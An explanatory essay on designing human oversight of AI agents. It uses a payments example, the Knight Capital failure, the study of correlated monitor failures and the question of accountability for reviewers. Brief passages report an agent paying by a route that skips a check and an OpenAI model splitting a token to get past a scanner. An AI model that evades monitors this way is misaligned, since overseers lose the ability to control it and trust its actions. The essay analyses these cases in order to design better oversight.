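- **Purposes:** Pay valid invoices by their due date.
- **Boundaries:** Never use the payroll account, and never edit a supplier's bank details.
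- **Considerations:** When cash is short, pay small suppliers first, because a late payment could bankrupt them.
- **Escalation triggers:** Ask a person about any new bank account, and about any supplier who would receive more than €20,000 in 30 days.

A new employee would pick up much of this from colleagues, and the manager could ask whether they understood why it mattered. An agent lacks that background, and talking to it may not change its behaviour. The manager therefore has to write down what an employee would take for granted.

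An agent needs to know the reasons for its rules as well as the rules themselves. An agent that knows only "pay small suppliers first" might favour a tiny subsidiary of a multinational, which is in no danger of bankruptcy. If it knows the rule is meant to protect suppliers that late payment could bankrupt, it can allow for that exception and for others that nobody has thought of. But a reason leaves the agent more to interpret, so the manager should use fixed rules where a mistake would be expensive.

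No manager can write a complete mandate at the first attempt, so the manager should use each inspection of the agents' work to revise it. The manager can also test a draft on simulated invoices, which would expose some gaps before any real money moves.

### Four ways a mandate can fail

Suppose the company pays the same €4,500 invoice twice. The loss could come from any of the four failures that the paper distinguishes:

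- **Specification:** The mandate does not mention duplicate invoices.
- **Translation:** The mandate forbids duplicates, but the engineers wrote a check that compares only invoice numbers, and the second copy has an extra zero in front of its number.
- **Compliance:** The check works, but an agent pays the invoice by a route that skips it.
- **Inspection:** Earlier audits found duplicates, but nobody read the results.

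Each failure needs a different repair. Rewriting the mandate won't help if the engineers mistranslated it, and a better check won't help if the agent can avoid it. The company can find the cause by reading the mandate, comparing it with the software's settings and replaying the payment. An inspection failure usually occurs in addition to one of the others, and explains why the company is still paying duplicates but not why it paid the first one.

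The paper holds the person who delegates the work responsible for specification failures, and the provider of the system responsible for translation and compliance failures. Inspection can fail on either side, because a manager may neglect the records or the provider may supply records that no one can read. This division suits the professor and her Secretary Agent better than a company. The paper explicitly leaves out cases where several people share the oversight or an institution delegates the work. At the payments company, the manager writes the mandate, engineers turn it into settings and someone else audits the results, so each may assume that another has checked the translation.

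The paper is a work of philosophy and does not test any of this. It warns that a company can keep an impressive mandate and regular inspection records without changing what its agents do. One sign of this would be a mandate that stays the same for a year while the audits keep finding faults.

### One reviewer's hour

In an average hour, the payment agents make 1,000 calls. The monitor raises four alarms, the tests for mandatory sign-off send ten more payments to a person, and the company audits ten calls at random. If each case takes two minutes, the work comes to

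*(4 + 10 + 10) × 2 minutes = 48 minutes*

One reviewer can do this with 12 minutes an hour to spare. That margin is small, because a single half-hour case uses up the spare time from more than two hours of work.

If all 24 cases join one queue, the average wait is about eight minutes, by the queueing formula for a single reviewer. If the reviewer interrupts audits to handle alarms and sign-offs as they arrive, those urgent cases wait less than two minutes on average. The reviewer should not audit their own decisions. With 14 decisions an hour and a 1% sample, one comes up for audit about once a day, and a colleague can take it.

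Now suppose the number of alarms doubles to eight an hour, perhaps because the monitor handles a new invoice format badly. The work then takes 56 minutes of each hour. Urgent cases still wait only about three minutes if the reviewer handles them first, so nobody outside the review team notices a problem. But to keep 12 minutes free, the reviewer has to cut audits from ten an hour to six. This reduces coverage at a bad time, because a sudden rise in alarms is a reason to look more closely at what the monitor is missing. It would be better to find out why the alarms doubled than to cut audits.

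If the company doubles its agents to 100, every part of the load doubles. There are eight alarms, 20 sign-offs and, at the same 1% rate, 20 audits, for a total of 96 minutes of work an hour. The company can then choose among several responses:

| Response | Work per hour | What gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a second reviewer | 48 minutes each | Nothing, but the company pays another salary |
| Let cases wait | 60 minutes, with 18 more cases waiting each hour | Timing |
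| Cut sign-offs to 10 and audits to 6 | 48 minutes | Coverage |
| Approve the 20 sign-offs in four batches of five, at four minutes a batch | 72 minutes | Resolution |
| Spend one minute on each case | 48 minutes | Probably accuracy |

Letting cases wait soon becomes unworkable, because 144 would be left at the end of an eight-hour day. The most tempting response is to spend one minute on each case, because that requires no rule change.

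The company doesn't have to double the audits, however. The precision of an estimated error rate depends almost entirely on how many calls the reviewer samples, not on their share of the total. Ten audits an hour therefore measure the error rate of 100 agents about as well as they did for 50, although they find a smaller share of the errors. If the company keeps ten audits and also approves sign-offs in batches, the work comes to 52 minutes. One person could just about manage that if each batch contains related payments, such as five invoices from one supplier. Beyond that point, the company needs another reviewer or fewer agents.

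### What tests of combined systems have found

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system for medical questions that imitates a hospital's hierarchy. Language models in three tiers play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each model rates the risk of a case, gives its reasons and a confidence from 0 to 1, and recommends whether to escalate it. Any one model can start an escalation, but the tier above can refuse the case and send it back with comments. Another model then combines all the opinions into a final assessment.

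With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the system chose the right action in 62.0% of medical triage questions, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives. It gave appropriate answers to 64.6% of prompts designed to provoke unsafe medical advice, compared with 60.6% for a system in which models debate. On a multiple-choice safety test it led by 92.0% to 91.3%, a difference smaller than the variation in its own score.

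Removing the models in the first tier hurt the system's performance most, and putting the strongest models there worked almost as well as using them in every tier. A company that saves money with a weak first monitor may therefore weaken its oversight more than it expects. Many of the system's requests for human help came when its models were more than 90% confident, mainly in cases they rated as high or critical risk. A monitor that escalates only when its confidence is low would not have sent those cases to a person.

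In a smaller study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's accuracy on triage from 40% to 60%. This result supports keeping a person in the sequence, though two in five answers were still wrong. All these tests used questions rather than actions with real consequences, and other language models graded some of the answers. The tests provide little evidence on whether clinicians could keep up with live cases.

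In *Beyond Autonomy*, Pan and Hou (2026) tested a combined system on 537 real tasks from a platform for managing chains of shops or branches. Simple queries, about 55% of the tasks, went straight to a gateway that checks permissions. For most changes to data, a second model reviewed the plan first. For the riskiest 15%, another model also checked the result and tried to repair any failure. The gateway held medium- and high-risk calls until a person confirmed them.

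An agent working alone let high-risk operations through without review at a rate of 12.8%, compared with 0.5% for the full system. Applying every check to every task gave almost the same rate, 0.6%, but cost more than twice as much and took 42 seconds a task instead of 22. It also completed slightly fewer tasks, because the extra checks caused timeouts and unnecessary interruptions.

The measure counts only missing reviews, so adding a reviewer improves it almost by definition, even if the reviewer's verdicts are wrong. Pan and Hou were also evaluating their own platform. The reviewing model wrongly objected in 5% to 8% of cases, which would be far too many at the payments company if the model read all 1,000 calls. Most of the remaining failures seem to have come from sorting tasks into the wrong group. The system initially missorted about 3.4% of tasks, and the group with the fewest checks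 had the highest rate of unreviewed high-risk operations, at 1.2%.

Tallam proposes measures that would make such systems easier to compare. Three of them bear directly on the trade-offs in the payments example:

- **Added delay:** how much time the checks add, as a share of the time that the action takes anyway.
- **Escalation rate:** the share of actions that go to a person. Tallam would keep this within a target range, since a very low rate suggests that risky actions are escaping review and a very high one exhausts the reviewers.
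- **Wrongful denials:** how often the system blocks an action that a correct policy would have allowed.

The payments company has four alarms and ten sign-offs per 1,000 calls, an escalation rate of 1.4%. Nearly all of its four alarms an hour are false, but a false alarm becomes a wrongful denial only if the reviewer upholds it. If the reviewer releases the payment a few minutes later, the error counts as delay. A company should report the three measures together, because it could improve one by making another worse.

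Tallam has tested only the core of the design, the software that applies the rules. It decided each case in 5 to 15 microseconds on average, and it correctly worked out what a subagent was allowed to do in all 5,000 random chains of delegation. When Tallam deleted one entry from a log whose entries were cryptographically linked, the software detected the deletion 88.2% of the time. It missed deletions at the end of the log because no later entry referred to the missing one. Regularly certifying the latest entry raised detection to 100%. This matters for the audit step because an auditor who samples the log can't find entries that someone has removed. The test used a simulated agent and didn't measure the escalation rate or wrongful denials in real work.

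### Knight Capital and Rule 15c3-5

Stock trading has a longer record of combining automated limits with human responsibility. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its trading software, which eventually cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

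In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to market, but missed the eighth. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that signaled to this program when an order was complete, and had not retested it. When the market opened, the new orders activated the old program, which kept buying and selling without detecting that the orders were complete. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

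Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account as the market opened, but the monitoring tool raised no alerts, did not display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. In the terms used for mandates, this was a failure of translation, because the limit set on paper was not built into the software.

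The staff also had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. While attempting a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old program on those servers too. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Even a perfectly attentive person would have struggled to diagnose the fault at that speed, but a simple automated comparison of incoming and outgoing orders could have stopped it.

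A rule requiring such controls was already in force. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. Its text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), combines several of the steps in the payments example:

- Software must reject orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look erroneous or duplicated.
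- The broker must keep these financial limits under its own direct and exclusive control, so it can't leave them to a customer.
- The broker must review at least once a year whether the controls work, and document the review.
- The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply and that the review took place.

The certificate gives one named person a reason to ask whether the limits work. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, the certificate is based on periodic tests of the controls. Knight's case shows that a certificate is worth little without such tests. Its chief executive signed one in March 2012 but, because of a drafting error, certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight's reviews had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not covered what would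 happen if the order-sending software failed. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

The order is good evidence that a person watching a screen can't replace an automatic limit. It is weaker evidence that the rule works, because Knight was subject to the rule and still failed, and no one can tell from a single case how many losses the rule has prevented.

The comparison with AI agents also fails in several ways. A trading limit applies to obvious quantities such as price, size and capital, whereas the professor did not know that refusals to students needed counting. Knight's old program was faulty but did not look for ways around a limit, whereas OpenAI's model split a token to get past a scanner. Brokers reach the market through a few exchanges, so a regulator can require a check at each point of entry, which it can't do for agents on the open web. Knight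 bore most of the loss itself, which gave it a strong reason to prevent another, but a company whose agent leaks customers' data may lose much less than its customers do.

The payments company is more like Knight than most users of agents are. Its agents' harmful actions mostly involve a specific amount of money and go through a bank, and the money lost is the company's own. It could adopt the main parts of the rule almost unchanged, including a yearly statement from its chief executive that someone has tested the limits.

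### When the monitor makes the agent's mistakes

A sequence of checks is useful only to the extent that the checks fail in different cases. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends several layers of monitoring "that hopefully have uncorrelated failure modes". But if the monitor runs on a model similar to the agent's, an invoice that fools one may fool the other. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI systems that monitor agents are open to the same risks as the agents. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their higher accuracy.

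The effect on a second check can be large. If two monitors each miss a share *m* of harmful calls, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m² + r × m × (1 − m)*

If two monitors each miss 17% of harmful calls, both would miss 2.9% of the calls if their misses were independent, and 10% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. If they always missed the same calls, both would miss 17%, and the second monitor would add nothing.

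The obvious remedy is to use **independent models**, such as a monitor from a different developer than the agent's, but the two models may still have learned from much of the same text and may rely on the same evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to pay an invoice while three strong models judge the payment, all reading the same email. If the email is a good forgery, all three can approve the payment, so they amount to one monitor. A better design would have one check read the email, another compare the invoice with the purchase order, and another look up who owns the bank account. A forger would then have to corrupt several records instead of one. Adding monitors can also give the reviewer more work. If a second monitor can raise alarms by itself and has the same false positive rate, the four alarms an hour can become eight, and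 the 48 minutes of work become 56.

A close relation between monitor and agent can also be an advantage. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about its own behaviour and rewarded answers that matched what it had done. This observer shared the agent's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so it could draw on the computation behind an action as well as the written record. It did substantially better than outside models that had the same training data, which is a good reason not to reject every monitor that resembles its agent. But the method rewards accurate reports of behaviour, not good judgement about invoices. An agent could truthfully report that it paid the account named on an invoice even if the invoice was forged.

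**Fixed rules** don't share a language model's errors. A list of confirmed bank accounts blocks a payment to any other account, however convincing the email requesting it. But fixed rules catch only failures that someone foresaw, and they are only as independent of the agent as the data they use. If the agent can edit the list of accounts, someone who deceives the agent can also get past the rule.

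**Human audit** adds a different kind of judge, but only for the few calls in the sample. If ten in every 100,000 calls are harmful and the monitor misses 17% of them, one harmful call gets past the monitor about every 59 hours. A 1% sample would include one of these about every three years. But if the agent and the monitor both misread a new invoice format, affecting 1% of all calls, the sample would include an example about every ten hours.

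The auditor also has to recognise the mistake, and people can miss the same mistakes as a model. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, developers approved nearly all the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. Someone with time to investigate would probably do better, but not if they read only the invoice and the agent's explanation, which is roughly the information the monitor had. An auditor who starts from the supplier's monthly statement has evidence that neither the agent nor the monitor used. They would quickly notice a forged invoice because it would be missing from the statement.

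## When a person can fairly be held accountable for an automated check

Suppose the monitor flags a forged invoice for €3,200, the employee on duty approves it anyway, and the company loses the money. The log shows the employee's name beside the approval, so the finance director wants to discipline them. There is a common argument that this would often be unfair:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they knew enough to recognise it, had the power to prevent it and had a real opportunity to use that power.
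2. People who review the work of fast agents often lack the knowledge, the power or the opportunity.
3. It is therefore often unfair to blame them for harm that they fail to stop.

The first premise has wide support in philosophy. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual conditions for moral responsibility. The person's actions must have contributed to the outcome, and the person must have understood the situation well enough. But ignorance is an excuse only if it isn't the person's own fault. An employee who skipped the training on forged invoices can't use ignorance as an excuse, and neither can a manager who never asked how many forgeries the monitor misses. The premise should therefore cover both what a person knew and what they would have known if they had taken reasonable care.

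Whether the second premise holds depends on the job. The payments reviewer sees about 24 cases an hour, can hold any payment and can phone a supplier when something looks odd. But they may still lack the knowledge to judge a payment if the screen shows only a convincing invoice and the agent's explanation. An employee who had to approve all 1,000 calls an hour would have no real opportunity to judge any of them. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* describes this kind of arrangement as "quasi-automation", because the person only rubber-stamps decisions.

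A person who approves automated decisions without reviewing them may still deserve some blame. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites a system at the US health insurer Cigna that reportedly let company doctors deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can spot a wrong denial in that time, so it would be unfair to blame a doctor for missing one. But a doctor who signs a batch knows they haven't read it, and it is fair to ask why they signed. How much blame they deserve depends partly on whether they could have refused without losing their job.

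Faas and colleagues tested how people see their own responsibility when software narrows their choices. Their 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone and had up to seven seconds to respond to each of ten emergencies. An AI system left them with six, four, two or only one possible action. In the last emergency, every action ended in a crash. Participants with only one action felt less responsible than the rest, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in less than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

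Participants with only one option also made the best decisions, because the software had removed all the wrong options. So the safest design was the one in which the overseer felt least responsible, and these participants did not hold the developer more responsible to compensate. The experiment measured feelings in a simulation, not how much responsibility anyone deserved. It still suggests that a company can't assume people feel responsible just because it has given them an "approve" button.

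### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can absorb the blame despite having had little control over what happened. The title compares such operators, whom Elish also calls "liability sponges", to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator, however, protects the technology's reputation instead of the person.

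One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's cooling water. The automatic safety system shut down the reactor and started backup pumps, as designed. But a pressure relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

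The operators faced many alarms at once and had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they switched off the backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Yet managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe and had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The control room's designers had not given the operators the reading they needed.

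The operators' decision to switch off the pumps made the accident much worse, and Elish doesn't claim they were blameless. They had the power to keep the pumps running and hours to do it, but other people's decisions had left them without the knowledge they needed. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) adds that an accountable person needs both discretion and something to lose, whereas someone in a moral crumple zone has something to lose but no discretion.

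The same thing could happen with AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who takes the blame for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous medication advice. In Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink similarly warns that officials may be formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions without having the time or understanding to influence them, which she calls setting the human up for failure. She would rather give people work they do well, such as hearing from those a decision affects, than have them double-check whether the software is accurate.

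Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the software and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the cause. A company that waits for an investigation before naming anyone may avoid blaming some people unfairly. But Elish chose these cases to explain an idea, so they don't show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

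Sometimes the nearest person does share the fault. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have braked if she had been watching the road, so some blame was fair, but it is harder to see why she alone faced criminal charges.

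### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" of an automated system, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* applies to agents:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If those reasons were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or running the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

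Suppose the finance manager decides to pay small suppliers before large ones. If the agents keep paying in the old order, they are not tracking the manager's reasons. A system can also track narrow reasons and miss broader ones. A self-driving car might respond correctly to every pedestrian and junction but not to its passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

Now suppose the monitor gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 100. The manager raises the alarm threshold from 50 to 70 to shorten the queue, and a forged invoice that scores 60 goes straight through. The two conditions apply differently to each party:

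| Party | Does the system track their reasons? | Can responsibility be traced to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Only in the cases that reach them | Not for this invoice, which they never saw |
| Manager who set the threshold | Yes, since a different threshold would have held the payment | Yes, if they knew, or should have found out, what the higher threshold would let through |
| Company that uses the agents | Yes, but perhaps its wish to save money more than its written policy | Only through particular people, such as whoever set the review budget |
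| Developer of the monitor | In how it scores invoices, but not in where the company set the threshold | Yes, for defects and for limits it knew about but did not disclose |

Tracking alone does not make a system good. If the manager cares only about keeping the queue short, a monitor that rarely raises an alarm tracks that reason perfectly. Tracing can also fail even when many people are involved. The developer may understand the scores but not the company's suppliers, while the manager knows the suppliers but doesn't understand the scores. The company then needs to train the manager or give the decision to someone who understands both.

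A reviewer's signature doesn't satisfy the tracing condition by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a person who reviewed 300 of an agent's proposals a day and approved its proposed freezes. It treats those approvals as evidence of badly designed oversight, because the error had entered earlier, when the agent relied on something it had inferred. The number of cases matters less here than the kind of check required. Over an eight-hour day, 300 cases leave 96 seconds for each, not much less than the two minutes in the payments example. Someone with the right records could check a bank account in that time, but could not uncover a hidden inference.

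### Answering without being at fault

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that whoever sets an agent's mandate must answer for harm even when it is unfair to blame the reviewer and everyone else took reasonable care. Under this "strict moral answerability", they owe an explanation for harm within their role even if they were not at fault. The term comes from strict liability in law, which does not require intention, recklessness or negligence.

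The argument begins with the duties that come with a role. Just as a driver must guard against collisions, someone who delegates work to an agent must guard against the harm it might do. They meet that duty by writing the agent's mandate, inspecting its work and revising the mandate. If harm occurs anyway, the people the duty was meant to protect can ask whether those precautions were adequate. An unpaid supplier can therefore demand an answer from the finance manager, even if the company can't reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

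The manager can be answerable for what happened without being to blame for it. The manager might justify what happened by showing that the agents were right to withhold the payment, or might offer an excuse by admitting that the mandate had a gap but showing that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. The manager could also show that the agents did not cause the harm or that it fell outside the manager's role. A manager who can do none of these may owe an apology and may deserve blame.

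The philosopher David Shoemaker would object to the strict part. On his view, people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, replies by distinguishing two kinds of opportunity. The manager may have had no chance to stop this payment, but did have an earlier chance to take precautions against payments of that kind.

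Kiener's reply is convincing for a duty to explain, because giving an explanation is a fairly small burden for the manager and may matter a great deal to the supplier. It is less convincing for punishment. Accountability in Bovens's sense includes possible consequences, and dismissing a manager who took every reasonable precaution would be as unfair as dismissing a reviewer who had no time. The paper leaves open the question of compensation, which is separate because the company can repay the supplier without blaming anyone.

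More than one party can be fully accountable for the same failure. The paper argues that one person's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's. If the monitor was defective and the manager had never tested it, the developer and the manager are each fully accountable. A company would still have to work out who answers first, and for what.

One objection concerns **moral luck**, the effect of chance on how people judge someone. Two managers might write identical mandates, but a forger might exploit the gap in only one of them. The paper replies that both managers are answerable for whatever happens within their roles. Luck affects whether they end up justifying their actions, excusing them or being blamed, but distinguishing fault from an innocent failure to foresee something should keep bad luck from counting as fault. That is right in principle, but people usually demand answers only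 after harm, so the unlucky manager still has a harder time. A company could reduce the difference by questioning both managers about their mandates every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Another objection is that written mandates and inspection records create an illusion of control. The paper accepts the risk but argues that its approach makes the illusion easier to detect. A real mandate includes reasons as well as rules, a real inspection compares patterns of behaviour with those reasons, and the manager remains answerable even if all the paperwork is in order. But someone has to look, and if the manager's superiors like the low costs and suppliers can't see the records, the illusion could last for years.

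### Whether accountability makes people better overseers

There is some reason to expect that holding reviewers accountable would make them more careful, although it could be fair without having that effect. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes "diffusion of responsibility", in which people who share a task unconsciously leave part of their responsibility to others, including automated systems. Reviewers who expect to explain their own decisions may be less inclined to do this.

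*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, measured how much an automated monitor can reduce people's vigilance. Eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events to notice, such as a gauge entering its danger zone. Some had a monitor that announced the events but failed to announce six of them. Students with the monitor missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed wrong advice from the monitor in about four of six other cases, although they knew that their gauges were always right. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for students without the monitor.

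Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer of both kinds of error when they had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Making an employee account only for paying invoices on time may therefore not lead them to check more carefully.

Results with professionals were weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way. If so, a company can't get the same benefit by announcing a new accountability policy.

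Later experiments are also mixed:

- *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes 52 students who identified targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.
- León, Chiou and Wilkins, in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, had 40 people manage resources together with an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more, which is a sign of cooperation but not of better checking.
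- *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that people who stood to lose more money were better at rejecting wrong AI advice about fake reviews. In the more recent experiments by Quattrociocchi and others, however, paying for correct answers barely helped.

Effort matters as well as motivation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, a bachelor's thesis that reviews this literature (Jauhiainen, 2025), concludes that accountability makes oversight effective. That conclusion is too strong, given the result with pilots. Accountability probably helps people who have the time and evidence to check, but it can't provide either. It might also make reviewers defensive. An employee who fears blame for one forged invoice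 can protect themselves by holding every doubtful payment, which leaves suppliers waiting for their money. None of these experiments followed people who reviewed AI agents for months, so the long-term effect is unknown.

### Records that make a decision traceable

To decide fairly who should answer for the forged invoice, an investigator needs to know what each person knew and could do at the time. The company would have to keep at least these records:

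- what the agent proposed, including the amount, the account and the documents it relied on
- what the monitor received, the score it gave, which version of the model was running and what the threshold was
- what the reviewer saw, how long they had, what they could do and whether they could still stop the payment
- the reviewer's reason for the decision, written at the time
- who set the threshold, the mandate and the number of reviewers, and what they knew about the error rates.

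Ordinary logs cover the first two items fairly well and often leave out the others. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium discussion site, recommends recording the aim of a decision, the limits on the person's authority and the reason for the judgement. Without a stated aim, people can rewrite the reason later to suit the outcome. A log that contains only the reviewer's name can help create a moral crumple zone, because investigators can trace the decision to the reviewer but no further.

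In the threshold example, even a complete log would show only that the invoice scored 60 and that the monitor raised alarms at 70. The manager chose 70 because the company refused to hire a second reviewer, but that reason might exist only in an email or in someone's memory. Too much detail can be as bad as too little. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* notes that a million machine-readable justifications are useless if no person can read them.

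Asking the agent or the monitor to explain itself is not a reliable substitute. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that an agent's account of its own behaviour is made up afterwards, and that regulators should rely only on records that the surrounding software captures as events happen. Those records should take priority, but an investigator can still use an agent's account to decide where to look, then check it against the log. OpenAI's model, for example, described in its comments how it was getting around a scanner.

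The records also have to show which system made the decision. An agent that stores memories or receives updates may behave differently in June than it did when the company tested it in January. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has changed. Without that trace, even an honest manager with complete payment records couldn't tell whether the test results still applied.

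### When a firm grows faster than its accountability

Automated checks let a company run far more agents than its staff could supervise. Stanford Law School describes an "accountability lag", in which AI expands an institution's ability to act faster than its ability to answer for its actions. One more automated decision adds almost no work, but explaining or correcting a disputed decision takes a person's time. The company may keep the same reviewer while the number of decisions grows, until that person can no longer properly review them. In the Cigna example, the company could deny claims in bulk, while each patient had to appeal individually.

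The article proposes measuring the lag by "accountability elasticity", which is how much an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows as its operations grow. The elasticity is 1 if the payments company doubles both its agents and this capacity, and 0 if it doubles only its agents.

A company that doubles its agents can often keep the same number of random audits. But someone has to review the case of every supplier who is wrongly refused payment, so the capacity to handle complaints has to grow with the number of mistakes. If a better monitor halves the error rate while the number of payments doubles, the number of mistakes stays the same and the company needs no extra staff for complaints. There is therefore a real risk that oversight will lag behind as a company expands, but this isn't inevitable.

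*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, another post on Futurium, accuses companies of buying automated monitors once human review can't keep up, presenting the monitors' clean reports as proof of care, and then expanding further. It compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when firms paid for their own ratings. The post offers no data on how monitors perform, and its claim that no human review can work goes too far. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more planted commands than people did, so removing such monitors could increase harm. But a company that uses a better check may still have nobody who will answer for the check's mistakes.

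A good remedy is to place more responsibility on those who design and pay for the system. *Governing AI Agents* suggests assigning liability by who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The reviewer has little ability to prevent the harm and few resources to put it right. The company chose the threshold, the staffing and the agents' permissions, and it has money or insurance. If liability depended only on fault, companies could use the agent's autonomy as an excuse and might even benefit from not controlling it. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* calls for strict liability for the same reason.

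Strict liability has drawbacks too. A small company can't inspect a model it rents, and a developer can't foresee every use of its monitor, so either could have to pay for mistakes that were mainly the other's fault. High potential costs might also stop companies from using agents that would make fewer mistakes than their staff. Much of the law here is still unsettled. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no court has yet divided responsibility between the person or company an agent acts for and the person who reviews its work.

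Companies can settle part of the question before they start using agents. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek, an executive at the invoicing software company Basware, says that accountability "follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". Wilczek would hold the executive who approves an agent's role responsible for that design, and an employee responsible only for decisions they are actually able to make. The payments company could name an executive to set the threshold and the review budget and have them sign for both each year, much as brokers' chief executives certify their trading controls. If that executive cut the budget so that the employee on duty had one minute per case instead of two, an investigator could later see who had made that decision.
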